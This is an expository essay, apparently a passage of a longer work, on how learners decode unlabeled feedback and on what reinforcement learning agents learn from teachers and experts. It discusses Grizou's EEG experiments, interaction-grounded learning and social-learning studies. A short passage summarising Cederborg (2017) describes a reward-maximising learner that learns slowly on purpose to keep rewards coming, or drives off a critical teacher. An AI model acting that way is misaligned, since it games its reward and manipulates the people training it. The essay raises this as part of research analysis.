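At the doors, suppose that the learner no longer sees its payoffs and hears only a ping or a buzz after each choice. The task is either LIT (choose the lit door) or LEFT (choose the left door, whatever the light does). After four rounds, the learner has this record:

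| Light | Choice | Sound | If the task is LIT | If the task is LEFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | ping | correct | correct |
| left | right | buzz | wrong | wrong |
| right | left | buzz | wrong | correct |
| right | right | ping | correct | wrong |

If the task is LIT, both pings followed correct choices and both buzzes followed wrong ones. If it is LEFT, each sound followed one correct choice and one wrong one. The sounds have more consistent meanings under LIT, so the learner should conclude that the task is LIT and that a ping means "correct".

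Real teachers make mistakes, so one clash should not always rule out a task. The learner can instead calculate how probable the sounds are under each task, using Butko and Movellan's method for unknown rates, with one rate of pings after correct choices and another after wrong ones. A particular sequence of $p$ pings and $q$ buzzes after choices of one kind then has probability $p!\,q!/(p+q+1)!$, which gives

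$$P(\text{sounds} \mid \text{LIT}) = \frac{2!\,0!}{3!} \times \frac{0!\,2!}{3!} = \frac{1}{9}, \qquad P(\text{sounds} \mid \text{LEFT}) = \left(\frac{1!\,1!}{3!}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{36}.$$

The four sounds favour LIT by 4 to 1. If the next four rounds go the same way, the ratio rises to 36 to 1.

The method works only if signals repeat. As Grizou notes, a user who pressed each of the nine buttons once would give the machine no reason to rule out any digit. If the machine knew the colours of the buttons, three or four presses would be enough to identify the digit.

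### When one task is the opposite of another

A third possible task, UNLIT, is to choose the door without the light. This reverses all four labels, so both pings followed wrong choices and both buzzes followed correct ones. UNLIT is therefore as consistent as LIT. More rounds of the same kind will not help, because "the task is LIT and a ping means correct" and "the task is UNLIT and a ping means wrong" always predict the same sounds. Armstrong and Mindermann's helper and saboteur were indistinguishable for a similar reason.

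*Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with a T-shaped maze. The user wants an agent to go to the left end of the top bar, but the agent knows only that the goal is at one of the two ends. After each move, it receives a signal that means either "correct" or "incorrect". If it only moves left and right along the bar, two opposite interpretations fit the signals equally well. If it only moves up and down the trunk, it learns what the signals mean, because going up is correct for either goal, but it doesn't learn which end the user wants. It has to move in both parts of the maze to learn both.

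The door task has no equivalent of the trunk. To learn what a buzz means, the learner would need an action that is wrong under both LIT and UNLIT, such as choosing neither door. If it tried this and heard a buzz, it would know that a buzz means "wrong" and that the task is LIT.

### Signals that never repeat exactly

A person who says the same word twice never makes exactly the same sound, so the learner cannot just check whether one signal has had two meanings. Grizou demonstrates this with a version of the PIN machine that has a blank map instead of buttons. The user privately divides the map into yellow and grey areas and clicks somewhere in the appropriate area.

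The machine labels all the clicks in ten ways, one for each digit. For each set of labels, it trains a classifier, a program that learns to predict labels from examples, and tests it on clicks left out of training. The labels for the right digit should divide the map into simple areas that are easy to learn, while those for a wrong digit usually produce a patchwork. Identifying the first digit may take 10 to 20 clicks.

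Sorting the clicks into groups before working out what each group means can fail. A user may click in two clumps, one on the left and one on the right, while dividing the colours between the top and bottom of the map, so that the clumps have nothing to do with the meanings. Grizou's method can handle this because its labels come from the possible tasks, not from how similar the clicks are. However, it assumes that people prefer simple maps.

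The machine also never treats its map as final. In one of Grizou's examples, a user enters the first digit by clicking on the left for yellow and in the middle for grey, then starts using the right side for yellow as well. A classifier fixed after the first digit would label the new clicks grey, because they are closer to the grey ones. The machine keeps testing different labels for new clicks, so it can learn that the right side also means yellow.

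### Experiments with brain signals

Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer first tried the approach in 2013 in a robotic setting, with speech as the unknown signal. Later experiments used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The brain responds differently when something goes wrong than when it goes as expected, but the recordings are noisy and vary a lot from person to person, so EEG systems usually need a long calibration.

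In *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control*, Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues asked four people to watch an agent move around a grid of 25 squares. In each run, the person knew the target square and silently judged whether each action was correct. The agent had to find the target from the person's EEG without knowing which responses meant "correct".

For each possible target, the agent labelled the past responses and measured how much the "correct" and "wrong" groups overlapped. If the responses consisted of a single number, and both groups had the same spread, the overlap would be

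$$\rho = e^{-d^2/8},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Identical groups have an overlap of 1. At $d = 2$ it is about 0.61, and at $d = 4$ about 0.14. The right target should produce the least overlap, because wrong targets mix the two kinds of response. The real recordings had 34 numbers per response, but the principle is the same.

The agent found the correct target in all 20 runs. It needed 85 actions on average, with a standard deviation of 32, or a little over four minutes at one action every three seconds. Ordinary calibration for such signals requires 300 to 600 examples.

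To avoid the problem of opposite tasks, the agent could also signal that it had reached the target. Doing this on any other square is wrong, so it serves the same purpose as choosing neither door. The agent also had to explore, because in simulations with recorded EEG, an agent that always pursued the most likely target never identified the correct one within 400 steps. Grizou and colleagues therefore gave the agent a bonus for actions for which predictions differed between the possible targets.

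Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015), in *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*, tested an improved version with eight people. Each session lasted 500 actions, and the target changed whenever the agent reached one. To help with opposite tasks, the researchers used the fact that EEG responses to errors have more power on average. They also simulated ordinary calibration using the same recordings:

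| Average per person | Without calibration | Simulated ordinary calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Actions until the first target, including calibration | 165 | 306 |
| Correct targets reached | 6.88 | 3.97 |
| Wrong targets reached | 1.50 | 0.10 |

After the first target, the agent needed only about 60 actions for each new one, because it already had labelled responses. But 12 of the 67 targets it reached were wrong, so the perfect record in the smaller experiment probably overstates how reliable the method is. The method also worked much better for some people than for others. One person's agent reached 16 correct targets and two wrong ones, while another's reached two correct and two wrong.

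Both experiments gave the agent a list of 25 targets. Grizou, de la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo (2025), in *Self-Calibrating BCIs*, replaced the list with a continuous range of faces that an image generator could produce. Twenty-nine people each kept a face in mind while watching others flash by at two per second. For any hypothetical target face $h$, the algorithm calculates how much each displayed face differs from $h$ and trains a model to predict these differences from the EEG. The score is

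$$S(h) = \frac{\text{prediction error with shuffled EEG}}{\text{prediction error with the real EEG}}.$$

The shuffling guards against meaningless consistency. If $h$ is very unlike all the displayed faces, its differences from them are all about the same, and a model can predict them well without using the EEG. In the door example, a task called "any door will do" would have a similar advantage, because every choice would be correct and no sound could have two meanings.

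Among 60 candidate faces, the true target ranked between sixth and seventh on average, compared with about 30th by chance. A search through a simplified space of faces produced faces that people should not be able to distinguish from the target. The researchers tested the method only on recorded data. They pooled the EEG from all the participants and matched it to newly generated faces, because the original recordings involved several different targets. It is unknown how well the method would work for one person in real time.

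### Interaction-grounded learning

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) does not require a list of tasks. In each round, the learner observes a context $x$ and chooses an action $a$. There is a reward $r$ of 0 or 1, but the learner never sees it. The learner receives only a feedback vector $y$, which might encode an image, a gesture or an EEG recording, and nothing marks it as good or bad. For example, a smart speaker might have to learn how its owner expresses pleasure or annoyance.

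The learner has to find a policy $\pi$ and a decoder $\psi$, which uses feedback to estimate the reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Xie and colleagues compare the policy's decoded reward with that of a deliberately bad policy, such as choosing at random. They need this comparison because a decoder that treated all feedback as good would always give the maximum decoded reward, whatever the policy.

Their central assumption is that the feedback depends only on the hidden reward. Once the reward is fixed, the context and the action make no further difference to $y$. If $V(\pi)$ is the true success rate of a policy, its average decoded reward is then

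$$V(\pi, \psi) = V(\pi)\,E[\psi(y) \mid r=1] + (1 - V(\pi))\,E[\psi(y) \mid r=0].$$

Subtracting the same expression for the bad policy gives

$$V(\pi, \psi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}}, \psi) = \bigl(V(\pi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\bigr) \times \Delta_\psi,$$

where $\Delta_\psi = E[\psi(y) \mid r=1] - E[\psi(y) \mid r=0]$ measures how well the decoder separates good feedback from bad. The learner can estimate the left side without ever seeing a reward, and tries to make it as large as possible.

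Good and bad could still be the wrong way round. A policy that always fails, combined with a decoder that takes bad feedback for good, makes both factors on the right negative and their product positive. What breaks the symmetry is that random choices usually fail. Suppose exactly one action is correct in each round, and perfect policies and decoders are available:

| Number of actions | Score of the right interpretation | Score of the reversed one |
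|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 9/10 | 1/10 |

With ten actions, the best policy scores 0.9 above random choice, while the worst scores only 0.1 below it. With two actions, these differences are equal, so this method cannot work with the two doors. Adding a third door that never gave a reward would fix this, provided the learner knew that random choices usually fail.

Some earlier systems for spelling with brain signals similarly rely on their designers knowing that only one flash in six should produce the response that marks the right letter. The learner can then tell the two kinds of response apart by how common they are.

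Xie and colleagues prove that under these conditions a learner with enough data finds a policy close to the best available. They also give an algorithm that learns during the interaction. It acts at random until it has enough data to rule out the reversed interpretation, then alternates between using what it has learned and exploring further. Their bound on its total losses grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the number of rounds, so a thousand times as many rounds should reduce the average loss per round about tenfold.

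One experiment tested the idea on handwritten digits. The learner saw an image of a digit and guessed what it was. The feedback was an image of a handwritten 1 if the guess was right and a 0 if it was wrong. After 60,000 random guesses, the learner identified 82.2% of digits correctly, averaged over 16 trials. A learner that received the actual reward for each guess reached 85.6%, and one that was told every right answer reached 90.6%. Hiding the reward therefore lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points, less than the variation between trials.

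This experiment satisfies the central assumption by design, because the feedback image depends only on whether the guess was right. Human feedback often depends on more than that. For example, a teacher who says "too high" after one mistake and "too low" after another is responding to the action as well as the failure.

### A reward button as evidence

In both approaches, the learner's task is to discover the reward. Cederborg and Oudeyer (2014), in *A social learning formalism*, argue that even an explicit reward needs interpreting. In their formalism, a press of a reward button is evidence about what the teacher wants, just like a demonstration, a gesture or a facial expression. The learner's goal is to do what the teacher wants, not to collect as many presses as possible.

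Studies of people training robots found that trainers sometimes give a robot in a bad state a positive reward to encourage it, even though they can see the state is bad and know what the robot should have done. A learner that took each reward to mean "this state is good" would mistake the bad state for a good one. When trainers had a separate button for encouragement, they used the reward button for this less often.

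In the formalism, a learner considers several interpretation hypotheses, which describe how the teacher's behaviour relates to what the teacher wants. For example, someone pressing a plus or minus button might be comparing the learner's latest action with the best possible action, with its previous two actions or with its previous seven. To see how these differ, suppose the learner finds an action that is better than anything it has done recently, though not the best possible, and repeats it:

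| What the teacher compares the action with | What the learner should receive |
|---|---|
| The best possible action | minus every time |
| The previous two actions | plus at first, then neither from the third time on |
| The previous seven actions | plus at first, then neither from the eighth time on |

Because the hypotheses predict different histories, the learner can use Bayes' rule to choose between them.

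A learner can also use a signal it understands to interpret one it does not. Cederborg and Oudeyer suggest that a learner could watch many demonstrations of a simple task, some of them failures, until it is confident it knows the task. It could then tell which demonstrations had failed and learn what the teacher's face looks like after a failure. Recognizing that expression would help it with harder tasks, where failures are more difficult to spot. Similarly, a learner that already knew a task could notice that its teacher rewarded some bad states, and conclude that not every reward means approval.

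Success is harder to define if no reward can be taken at face value. Cederborg and Oudeyer judge an action by the teacher's "informed preferences", roughly what the teacher would want if they knew and understood everything they considered relevant. Suppose a robot cleans an apartment and the teacher is delighted with the result, unaware that the noise disturbed the neighbours. If the teacher would have objected on learning this, the robot chose badly, whatever reward it received. However, experimenters cannot measure this kind of success directly.

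*Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers* (Cederborg, 2017) describes how a learner that maximised button presses might behave. If the teacher planned to stop giving rewards once the task was mastered, the learner could learn slowly on purpose. If the teacher mostly gave punishments, the learner could make the interaction so unpleasant that the teacher left. A learner that wanted to know what the teacher wanted would still find a very critical teacher useful, because the criticism would show which actions to avoid.

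Like Fido, the dog that wanted only biscuits, the learner at the doors benefits from working out its teacher's wishes only if following them earns it more reward. This holds for the TEACHER but not necessarily for every teacher.

### What the designers had already told the learner

Each of these methods solves part of the problem by assuming an answer to another part:

| Method | What the designer supplies | What the learner works out |
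|---|---|---|
| Grizou and colleagues | which input carries the signals, what kinds of meaning they can have, the possible tasks, and which actions are correct for each | the task and what each signal means |
| Xie and colleagues | which input carries the feedback, that it depends only on a hidden reward, and that random actions usually fail | which feedback is good and which actions earn it |
| Cederborg and Oudeyer | that a teacher wants something, and possible ways of interpreting the teacher's behaviour | which interpretation fits and what the teacher wants |

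Grizou's method and Cederborg and Oudeyer's formalism both assume a teacher with something to convey. Xie and colleagues include no teacher in their mathematics, only an environment whose feedback reflects a reward, but they still assume that the feedback has a meaning for the learner to find.

*Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP* (Woodward and Wood, 2012) is the most explicit about assuming that a teacher exists. Its proposed learner starts with a model of the teacher, including what the teacher believes about the task and about the learner. The learner could use this model to decide, for example, to interrupt a lesson it already understood and ask about something else. The proposal requires a teacher to be present for the learner to learn at all. All of these methods therefore decode a teacher's signals without having to discover that there is a teacher.

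### Could consistency reveal a teacher?

Grizou's method could, however, help an agent discover that a teacher exists if its list of possibilities included "nobody is teaching". The EEG experiments did not include that possibility. The algorithm in *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* divides all the probability among the 25 targets, so it always ranks some target as the most likely, even if the signals are noise.

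In the door example, it is easy to add the missing hypothesis that the sounds have nothing to do with the learner's choices. Under this hypothesis, pings have a single unknown rate across all rounds. The example's four sounds, two pings and two buzzes, then have a probability of $2!\,2!/5! = 1/30$, compared with 1/9 under LIT. After eight rounds of the same pattern, the sounds are about 25 times as probable under LIT.

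This overstates the evidence, because the learner chose LIT after hearing the sounds. It should average over all the tasks it considered possible. If LIT, UNLIT, LEFT and a matching task, RIGHT, are equally likely beforehand, eight rounds favour some task over noise by about 13 to 1. A longer list of tasks would weaken the evidence further, although more rounds could make up for this. The learner does not have to settle whether the task is LIT or UNLIT, since both count equally as evidence that the sounds mean something. "Any door will do" gains no support, because it gives the sounds the same probability as noise does.

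Consistency can therefore show that the signals depend on what the learner does in a way that fits some task, but not that anyone is teaching. A metal detector's signals get stronger as it gets closer to metal, so they would fit the task "find the metal" extremely well, even though the detector has no intention of guiding anyone.

A harder task gives somewhat better evidence. The grid experiments had 25 squares and five actions, which makes 125 combinations, each either correct or wrong. Listing them all would take up to 125 bits. Naming one of 25 targets takes fewer than five, as long as the learner already has a planner that can work out which actions lead to the target. If the signals fitted a target across most of the grid, the learner would have good reason to describe them in terms of a goal, as in Orseau and colleagues' test for agents. But the metal detector's signals also have a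 short description, in terms of distance. To rule out a source like that, the learner would still need to see the source change its signals when they failed to have an effect.

A lack of consistency is also hard to interpret. Suppose a teacher wants the learner to alternate between the doors, but the learner considers only the tasks LIT, UNLIT, LEFT and RIGHT. The teacher's pings and buzzes may then fit none of these tasks better than chance, and a learner that relied on consistency would mistake a reliable teacher for noise.

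## What learning from reward alone produces

Following a light at the two doors earns a reward 80% of the time, regardless of what controls the light, so a learner that seeks only reward gains little from most of the distinctions drawn so far.

A small change to the game makes it useful for the learner to know whether the source is responsive. Suppose the learner has a third action, "call", which reduces its reward by 0.05. If the source is responsive, a call brings a light with probability 0.9. Otherwise, the call has no effect on the light. The learner can call in a dark round, one that starts without a light, and then choose a door.

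A guess in a dark round wins half the time, and a light raises this to 80%. A call to a responsive source is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 on average. If the learner gives the responsive source a probability of $p$, and counts only the current round, calling pays when

$$0.27\,p > 0.05, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{0.05}{0.27} \approx 0.19.$$

Future rounds lower this threshold, because one light in answer to a call settles the matter. After that, calling gains the learner 0.27 − 0.05 = 0.22 in every dark round. If it expects $N$ more dark rounds and would give up after a single failed call, the first call pays when

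$$p\,(0.27 + 0.9 \times 0.22 \times N) > 0.05.$$

With 100 more dark rounds to come, a call is worth trying if $p$ exceeds about 0.0025. Even a learner that thinks a responsive source is a thousand times less likely than an unresponsive one should try a call if it expects more than about 250 further dark rounds. Butko and Movellan had to reward their robot for information itself, but here the ordinary payoffs make the information worth having.

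Reward alone favours learning only whether something responds. A wired device that answers calls yields the same reward as a mind that does. Reward would favour telling them apart only if the learner met situations where the two behave differently and the difference changes the learner's best action.

The discussion so far concerns what an ideal learner should do, but a real learning algorithm may never reach that ideal. Between 2017 and 2023, several groups studied what reinforcement learners learn when trained alongside other agents.

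### Using a teacher without a concept of one

In *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, Borsa, Heess and colleagues (2019) asked whether a learner needs an explicit model of another agent to learn from it. Their learner searched two rooms for a goal in one of eight corners. A second agent, the "teacher", knew the right corner and walked straight there, then reappeared somewhere else and did it again, ignoring the learner throughout. The learner earned reward for reaching the goal but none for watching or following the teacher.

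When the learner could see the goal, the teacher made no difference. When the learner could not see the goal, it did about as well at first as a learner on its own, and then became clearly better. Borsa and colleagues point out that adding a visible teacher cannot hurt an ideal learner, since every policy that ignores the teacher is still available. According to *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), a learner cannot learn from reward to use an expert if it already sees everything that determines its reward, keeps a separate entry for every situation, and gets the same reward whatever the expert does. Other agents become useful when they reveal something the learner cannot see, such as which door leads to a reward.

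In a harder version, the learner could see only a room-sized area around itself, so it had to keep up with the teacher to benefit. It learned to find the teacher and follow it to the goal, and could also do this in a new nine-room layout without further training. But without the teacher, the learner stayed in its starting room unless it could see a goal, as if waiting for the teacher. The researchers fixed this by hiding the teacher more and more often during training, until the learner could do the task alone.

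Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017) reported these results in the first version of the study. The later version adds two tasks in which simply following the teacher would be a mistake. Both involve two fruits that look the same to the learner.

In the first task, the fruit that is good for the teacher is bad for the learner, and only the teacher knows which is which. A learner with memory started watching where the teacher was heading and going for the other fruit. In the second task, neither agent knows which fruit is good. The teacher tries one at random and briefly turns one of two colours, depending on whether the fruit was good. The learner started waiting for the colour and then going straight to the good fruit, which avoided the risk of a small penalty.

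The second task comes close to decoding an unknown signal, because the learner was not told what the colours meant and worked it out from its own rewards. However, the designers helped it by putting the teacher's position in a separate input channel. The channel had no label, but it meant the learner never had to distinguish the teacher from the walls and floor.

Borsa and colleagues write that their learner has no notion of the teacher's agency. They did not build one in, but the network may have formed one during training. The learner's success at the task cannot show whether it did.

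### When reward gives nothing to learn from

A learner searching eight corners will eventually find the goal by chance, even without help. It can then connect these rewards with the teacher's movements. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when such rewards are very rare.

Suppose the reward lies behind a locked door, and a novice that has never opened it sees an expert do so with a key. A standard way of training the novice is to adjust the parameters $\theta$ of its network in the direction

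$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R_t,$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ the novice's action and $R_t$ the total reward it receives afterwards. Actions become more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. If the novice earns nothing in that episode, every $R_t$ is zero and so is the whole sum. It has just seen how to open the door, and its network stays exactly as it was.

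Ndousse and colleagues tested this in a game called Goal Cycle. Three identical tiles lie on a grid, and an agent has to visit them repeatedly in the right order, which it isn't told. It earns 1 point for the first tile it reaches and for each further correct tile, and loses 1.5 for a wrong one. A guess at the second tile is right half the time, so guessing loses 0.25 points on average. An agent that guesses anyway learns the order and can collect rewards for the rest of the episode, but a novice has to discover this through a series of losses.

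The novices shared the grid with experts, who had learned the game with small penalties that gradually increased and had no inside information about the order. The experts turned from red to blue as they collected rewards, which showed how well they were doing.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, every novice learned to touch one tile and stop, whether or not experts were present. Ndousse and colleagues then gave the novices a second objective: to predict the next image they would see from the current one and their own action. With this objective, a demonstration changes the network even if it brings no reward, because predicting the next image accurately requires predicting where the expert will go. Most of the novices trained this way did better than the experts. They waited while an expert tried out the tiles and incurred the penalties, then followed once the order was clear.

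Novices with the prediction objective still stopped after one tile when they trained alone. Even when they trained with experts, some runs failed completely. When exploring wrong tiles carried no penalty, novices did not come to rely on the experts at all.

The successful novices had learned a fairly general skill. They followed new experts in a version of the game with four tiles and in a maze with a single goal, and easily outperformed agents that had trained alone. They also became dependent on experts, as Borsa and colleagues' learner had. One novice gradually lost its ability to play the game by itself as it continued training with experts, but it kept that ability when the researchers instead had it spend three quarters of its further training alone.

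Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the learner with raw perceptions. The novices were not told which parts of the image belonged to another agent. The extra objective used only what they saw and did, but it was still an addition to reward. The novices that learned from reward alone never made use of the experts in front of them.

If its first few calls happened to go unanswered, or it rarely tried calling, the learner could settle into never calling even though calling would increase its payoff. The lights at the two doors don't pose this problem, because the learner gets a payoff after every choice and can soon connect it with the light.

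### Remembering an expert

In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) moved the game into a simulated three-dimensional landscape, with coloured spheres in place of tiles. With five spheres, a randomly chosen order has a one in twelve chance of being right. A scripted expert was programmed with the correct order. During training it appeared and disappeared at random, so that the learner would benefit from remembering what it had seen.

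To measure how much the learner gets from the expert, they compare its score with the expert present throughout ($A_{\text{full}}$), for the first half only ($A_{\text{half}}$) and never ($A_{\text{solo}}$). With $E$ for the expert's own score, the measure is

$$CT = \frac{A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}} - 2A_{\text{solo}}}{2E}.$$

A learner that follows the expert perfectly but remembers nothing earns as much as the expert in the first case, half as much in the second and nothing in the third, so it scores (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. A learner that also remembers perfectly scores 1, and one that never needed the expert scores 0.

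In a small, flat world, training went through four phases. The learner first explored with little success. It then began to follow the expert, and the measure rose to 0.75. Next it learned to remember the route after the expert had gone, and the measure approached 1. Finally, the measure fell back towards 0 while the score kept rising, because the learner had worked out how to find the order by trying spheres itself. Learners that never had an expert did not reach this stage and avoided the spheres. A learner motivated by reward can therefore need a teacher only temporarily, and may stop following it once it can succeed alone.

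Bhoopchand and colleagues made the worlds harder as the learner improved, so that the expert stayed useful. They then checked that the agent was really copying. Each order could be followed in either direction for the same reward, but the expert showed only one direction. In 1,000 trials, every circuit the agent completed went in the expert's direction. When an expert demonstrated a wrong order, the agent copied that too and kept repeating it after the expert had left. The experts in training had all been nearly perfect, so the agent had never had a reason not to copy one.

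The agent needed help that a learner with only raw perceptions would not have. During training, its network also had to predict the expert's position, and the simulator supplied the correct answer. Bhoopchand and colleagues call this an "attention loss". Without it, the agent treated other agents as background noise and scored 0. It also scored 0 without a memory or without an expert. They describe the ability as learned purely from individual reward, given a few built-in biases, but this bias trains the network to locate the other agent. Ndousse and colleagues' novices had to predict the whole image and got no such hint.

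Bhoopchand and colleagues think a stronger learning algorithm or a simpler world might make the hint unnecessary. That seems plausible, and the failures of these fairly small networks are weak evidence about what a larger one could do. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) provides a new setting for such experiments. In the same year, Fernando and colleagues rewarded agents for the interaction itself, whereas the earlier agents had to find the other agent useful for some task.

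### What another agent can see

Following an expert requires attention to where it goes, but some tasks also reward attention to what another agent can see. In experiments with chimpanzees, subordinates got more food when a dominant chimpanzee could not see some of it. Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020) built a simplified version of these experiments in a grid world in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

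The learner played the subordinate. It gained 1,000 points for eating the food if the food was outside the dominant's field of view and lost 1,000 if it was inside. It also lost a tenth of a point with each step. After 20 million steps, the best agents took the food in 93% of the cases where it was safe and left it alone in 99% of the cases where it was not.

The agents' success depended on how they perceived the grid. The successful ones saw everything relative to their own position and moved "forward" or "left". Agents that saw the grid as a fixed map and moved "north" or "west" took 78% of the safe food, and agents that combined their own viewpoint with compass directions took 33%. But the map worked better when a network only had to judge whether the dominant could see the food, so much of the reward learners' difficulty was in turning that judgement into movement.

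Labash and colleagues call this "level 0" perspective taking, because the agents needed extensive training on a task that chimpanzees and children solve without any. They do not claim that the agents reconstructed the dominant's view. The agents also received the dominant's position and the direction it faced as separate inputs. Nothing in the task requires the dominant to see. If the dominant were replaced by a heat lamp that spoiled any food in its beam, the same training would produce the same behaviour.

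### Cues in unfamiliar situations

We can test whether a learner has understood another agent, or only learned a rule for a particular task, by changing the task. In *The SocialAI School*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023) drew on experiments with children to design a set of small worlds for this purpose. The learner usually has to find a hidden apple with the help of a scripted partner.

In the pointing experiment, the partner pointed to the one object of two that gave access to the apple. The agents trained on this task with boxes, switches, levers and other devices, and also practised opening a single door with no partner around. In the test, the partner pointed to one of two doors, so an agent that understood pointing would have opened that door. The agents succeeded in 95.2% of the training tasks and 45.2% of the tests, no better than guessing. They had learned what pointing meant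 for each familiar object, but not that the partner points to the object worth using. Spoken hints about the object's colour, or about how close the agent was to it, gave the same result.

Another experiment tested whether learners pick up their partner's role in a joint task. One player pushes a marble across the room, and the other then pushes it to a machine that produces apples. An earlier study had found that children who had practised one role learned the other faster, while apes did not. The artificial learners resembled the apes: agents that had practised the second role with a partner learned the first role no faster than agents that had practised the second role alone, and slightly more slowly if they had no other training. Kovač and colleagues suspect that the agents with a partner had learned to wait for the marble, a habit that works against them in the first role.

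*The SocialAI School* includes a task in which the learner must make eye contact with its partner and say "Help, please" before the partner will give any hints. Agents trained only on the full task never solved it, but agents that first practised easier versions did. In some of those versions, the partner fetched the apple without being asked. In another experiment, the partner's hints were reliable after such an introduction and random before it, and the agents never learned to tell the two kinds apart consistently.

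The pointing result is the most telling because it tests the kind of generalization that would make a concept of another agent useful. A learner that meets many partners with many signals could store a separate rule for each, or it could learn that partners indicate what is useful and apply that to new signals. These agents did not learn the general rule from training on five kinds of object. More varied training might teach it, but this experiment does not show how much would be needed.

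### What the trained networks represent

All the successes so far consist of behaviour, and fairly simple rules could account for them:

| What the agents learned to do | A rule that would be enough |
|---|---|
| follow a teacher to a hidden goal (Borsa and colleagues) | stay close to the moving shape |
| take the fruit the teacher does not want (Borsa and colleagues) | go to the fruit that the moving shape is not approaching |
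| let an expert pay the penalties (Ndousse and colleagues) | wait until a shape has gone round the tiles, then take the same route |
| avoid food the dominant can see (Labash and colleagues) | avoid food on the side this shape is facing |

None of these rules includes a goal, a preference or a mind. The networks could still contain something richer, so two of the groups examined the networks' internals.

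Labash and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the activity of each layer of their networks to predict whether the dominant could see the food. It was reliable for three of the four types of agent. It did best on the middle layers and worse on the raw input, which suggests that the networks computed this information rather than just passing it along. But in this task, eating the food incurs a 1,000-point penalty exactly when the dominant can see it, so the probe cannot distinguish a network that represents what the dominant sees from one that represents which food is bad to eat.

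Bhoopchand and colleagues trained a classifier to detect the expert's presence from the agent's memory, then picked out the single unit on which it relied most. The activity of this "social neuron" clearly indicated whether the expert was there. Another unit was active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, whether or not it was following anyone or had just received a reward. The expert's presence was much harder to detect in agents trained without the attention loss, so the hint this loss gave about the expert's position was at least partly responsible for the clear signal.

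This is good evidence that the agent tracks the expert. When trained without the attention loss, the agent could not use the expert, which fits the idea that it needs some representation of the expert. But removing the loss changed the whole course of training, so the result doesn't show what this one unit contributes to a decision.

Bhoopchand and colleagues go further and write that the unit captures the notion of agency, but their own tests give reason to doubt this. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* explains that the human expert in the standard tests was a recording of a team member's movements, made once for each task and replayed by the simulator. The agent could not affect the recording but still learned the route from it, so it does not need an expert that responds to it. Showing that the unit represents agency would require comparing its activity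 around experts with its activity around things that move just as much but have no destination, such as a ball rolling around the landscape. If the unit did not activate for the ball, it would at least distinguish purposeful movement from movement in general.

Using a probe also requires knowing what to look for. The researchers knew when the expert was present and searched for a unit that matched. As with the clips that came to stand for mass and charge, the researchers supplied the label, and the agent does not use it.

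### Is reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities, including social intelligence, can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. An agent surrounded by other agents can usually earn more reward if it anticipates what they will do, so on this view a good enough learner would learn to anticipate them without anyone building the ability in.

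The proposal drew several replies. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objects to expressing everything an agent cares about as a single number. That objection matters for agents with conflicting goals, but not much for a learner that only wants to pick the right door. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) argues that the proposal is too vague to mean much, and that its proponents repeat it instead of giving specific evidence. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) denies that maximising reward explains social intelligence, among other things, and sees a large overlap between the proposal and radical behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by its history of rewards and punishments.

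In *No agent is an island*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2023) argue that natural intelligence emerged in networks of interacting agents, and that nobody can understand it by studying one agent in isolation. Reward can still be important on this view, but the focus shifts to where rewards come from, since a world full of other agents rewards abilities that an empty one does not.

The charge of vagueness is partly fair, because "reward is enough" could mean at least two things. It could mean that the policy that earns the most reward in a rich enough world would look socially intelligent. The experiments give this some support, since following an expert, waiting for it to take the risks and keeping food out of a rival's sight all earned reward and all look like social skills. It could also mean that a learner trained on reward will find that policy. The evidence for this is mixed.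 Ndousse and colleagues' novices needed a prediction task, Bhoopchand and colleagues' agent needed to be shown where the expert was, and the agents that had to ask for help needed easier versions first or, in another experiment, a bonus for encountering new words. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that better algorithms would need less help, and may well be right.

Better algorithms would not remove the limit that the two doors illustrate. Even a perfect reward maximiser has no reason to work out whether the source that answers its calls is a teacher or a relay. It might still end up representing a teacher as something with a goal, if that were the most efficient way to predict many different teachers. The concept would then come from the need to predict efficiently, with reward supplying only the reason to predict.

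A present-day language model can reason explicitly about a grader it never perceives, for instance by considering what the grader is likely to want, and developers often train such models further with rewards. But these models learned from human text before they received any reward, so they cannot show that reward alone would have produced the idea of a grader. The same problem affects the language models in *The SocialAI School*. After only five worked examples, GPT-4 found the right box in 75% of trials when a partner named its colour, where guessing would give 50%. With examples about other objects, it fell to 55%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results are a poor guide to current models. A real test would need a learner about as capable as these models that had never encountered any text.

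## Whether this is a minimal theory of mind

Suppose such a learner existed and had learned to treat the light as the work of something with a goal. Whether it had a theory of mind would depend on what a theory of mind has to represent. Premack and Woodruff required a creature to attribute mental states such as purposes and beliefs. Butterfill and Apperly ask how much a creature could do with something simpler.

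Butterfill and Apperly compare the problem to avoiding poisonous food. Someone with no concept of a toxin can stay fairly safe by rejecting whatever smells foul, because foul smells often go with toxicity. They ask whether a creature could similarly represent some simpler fact that usually indicates what others believe.

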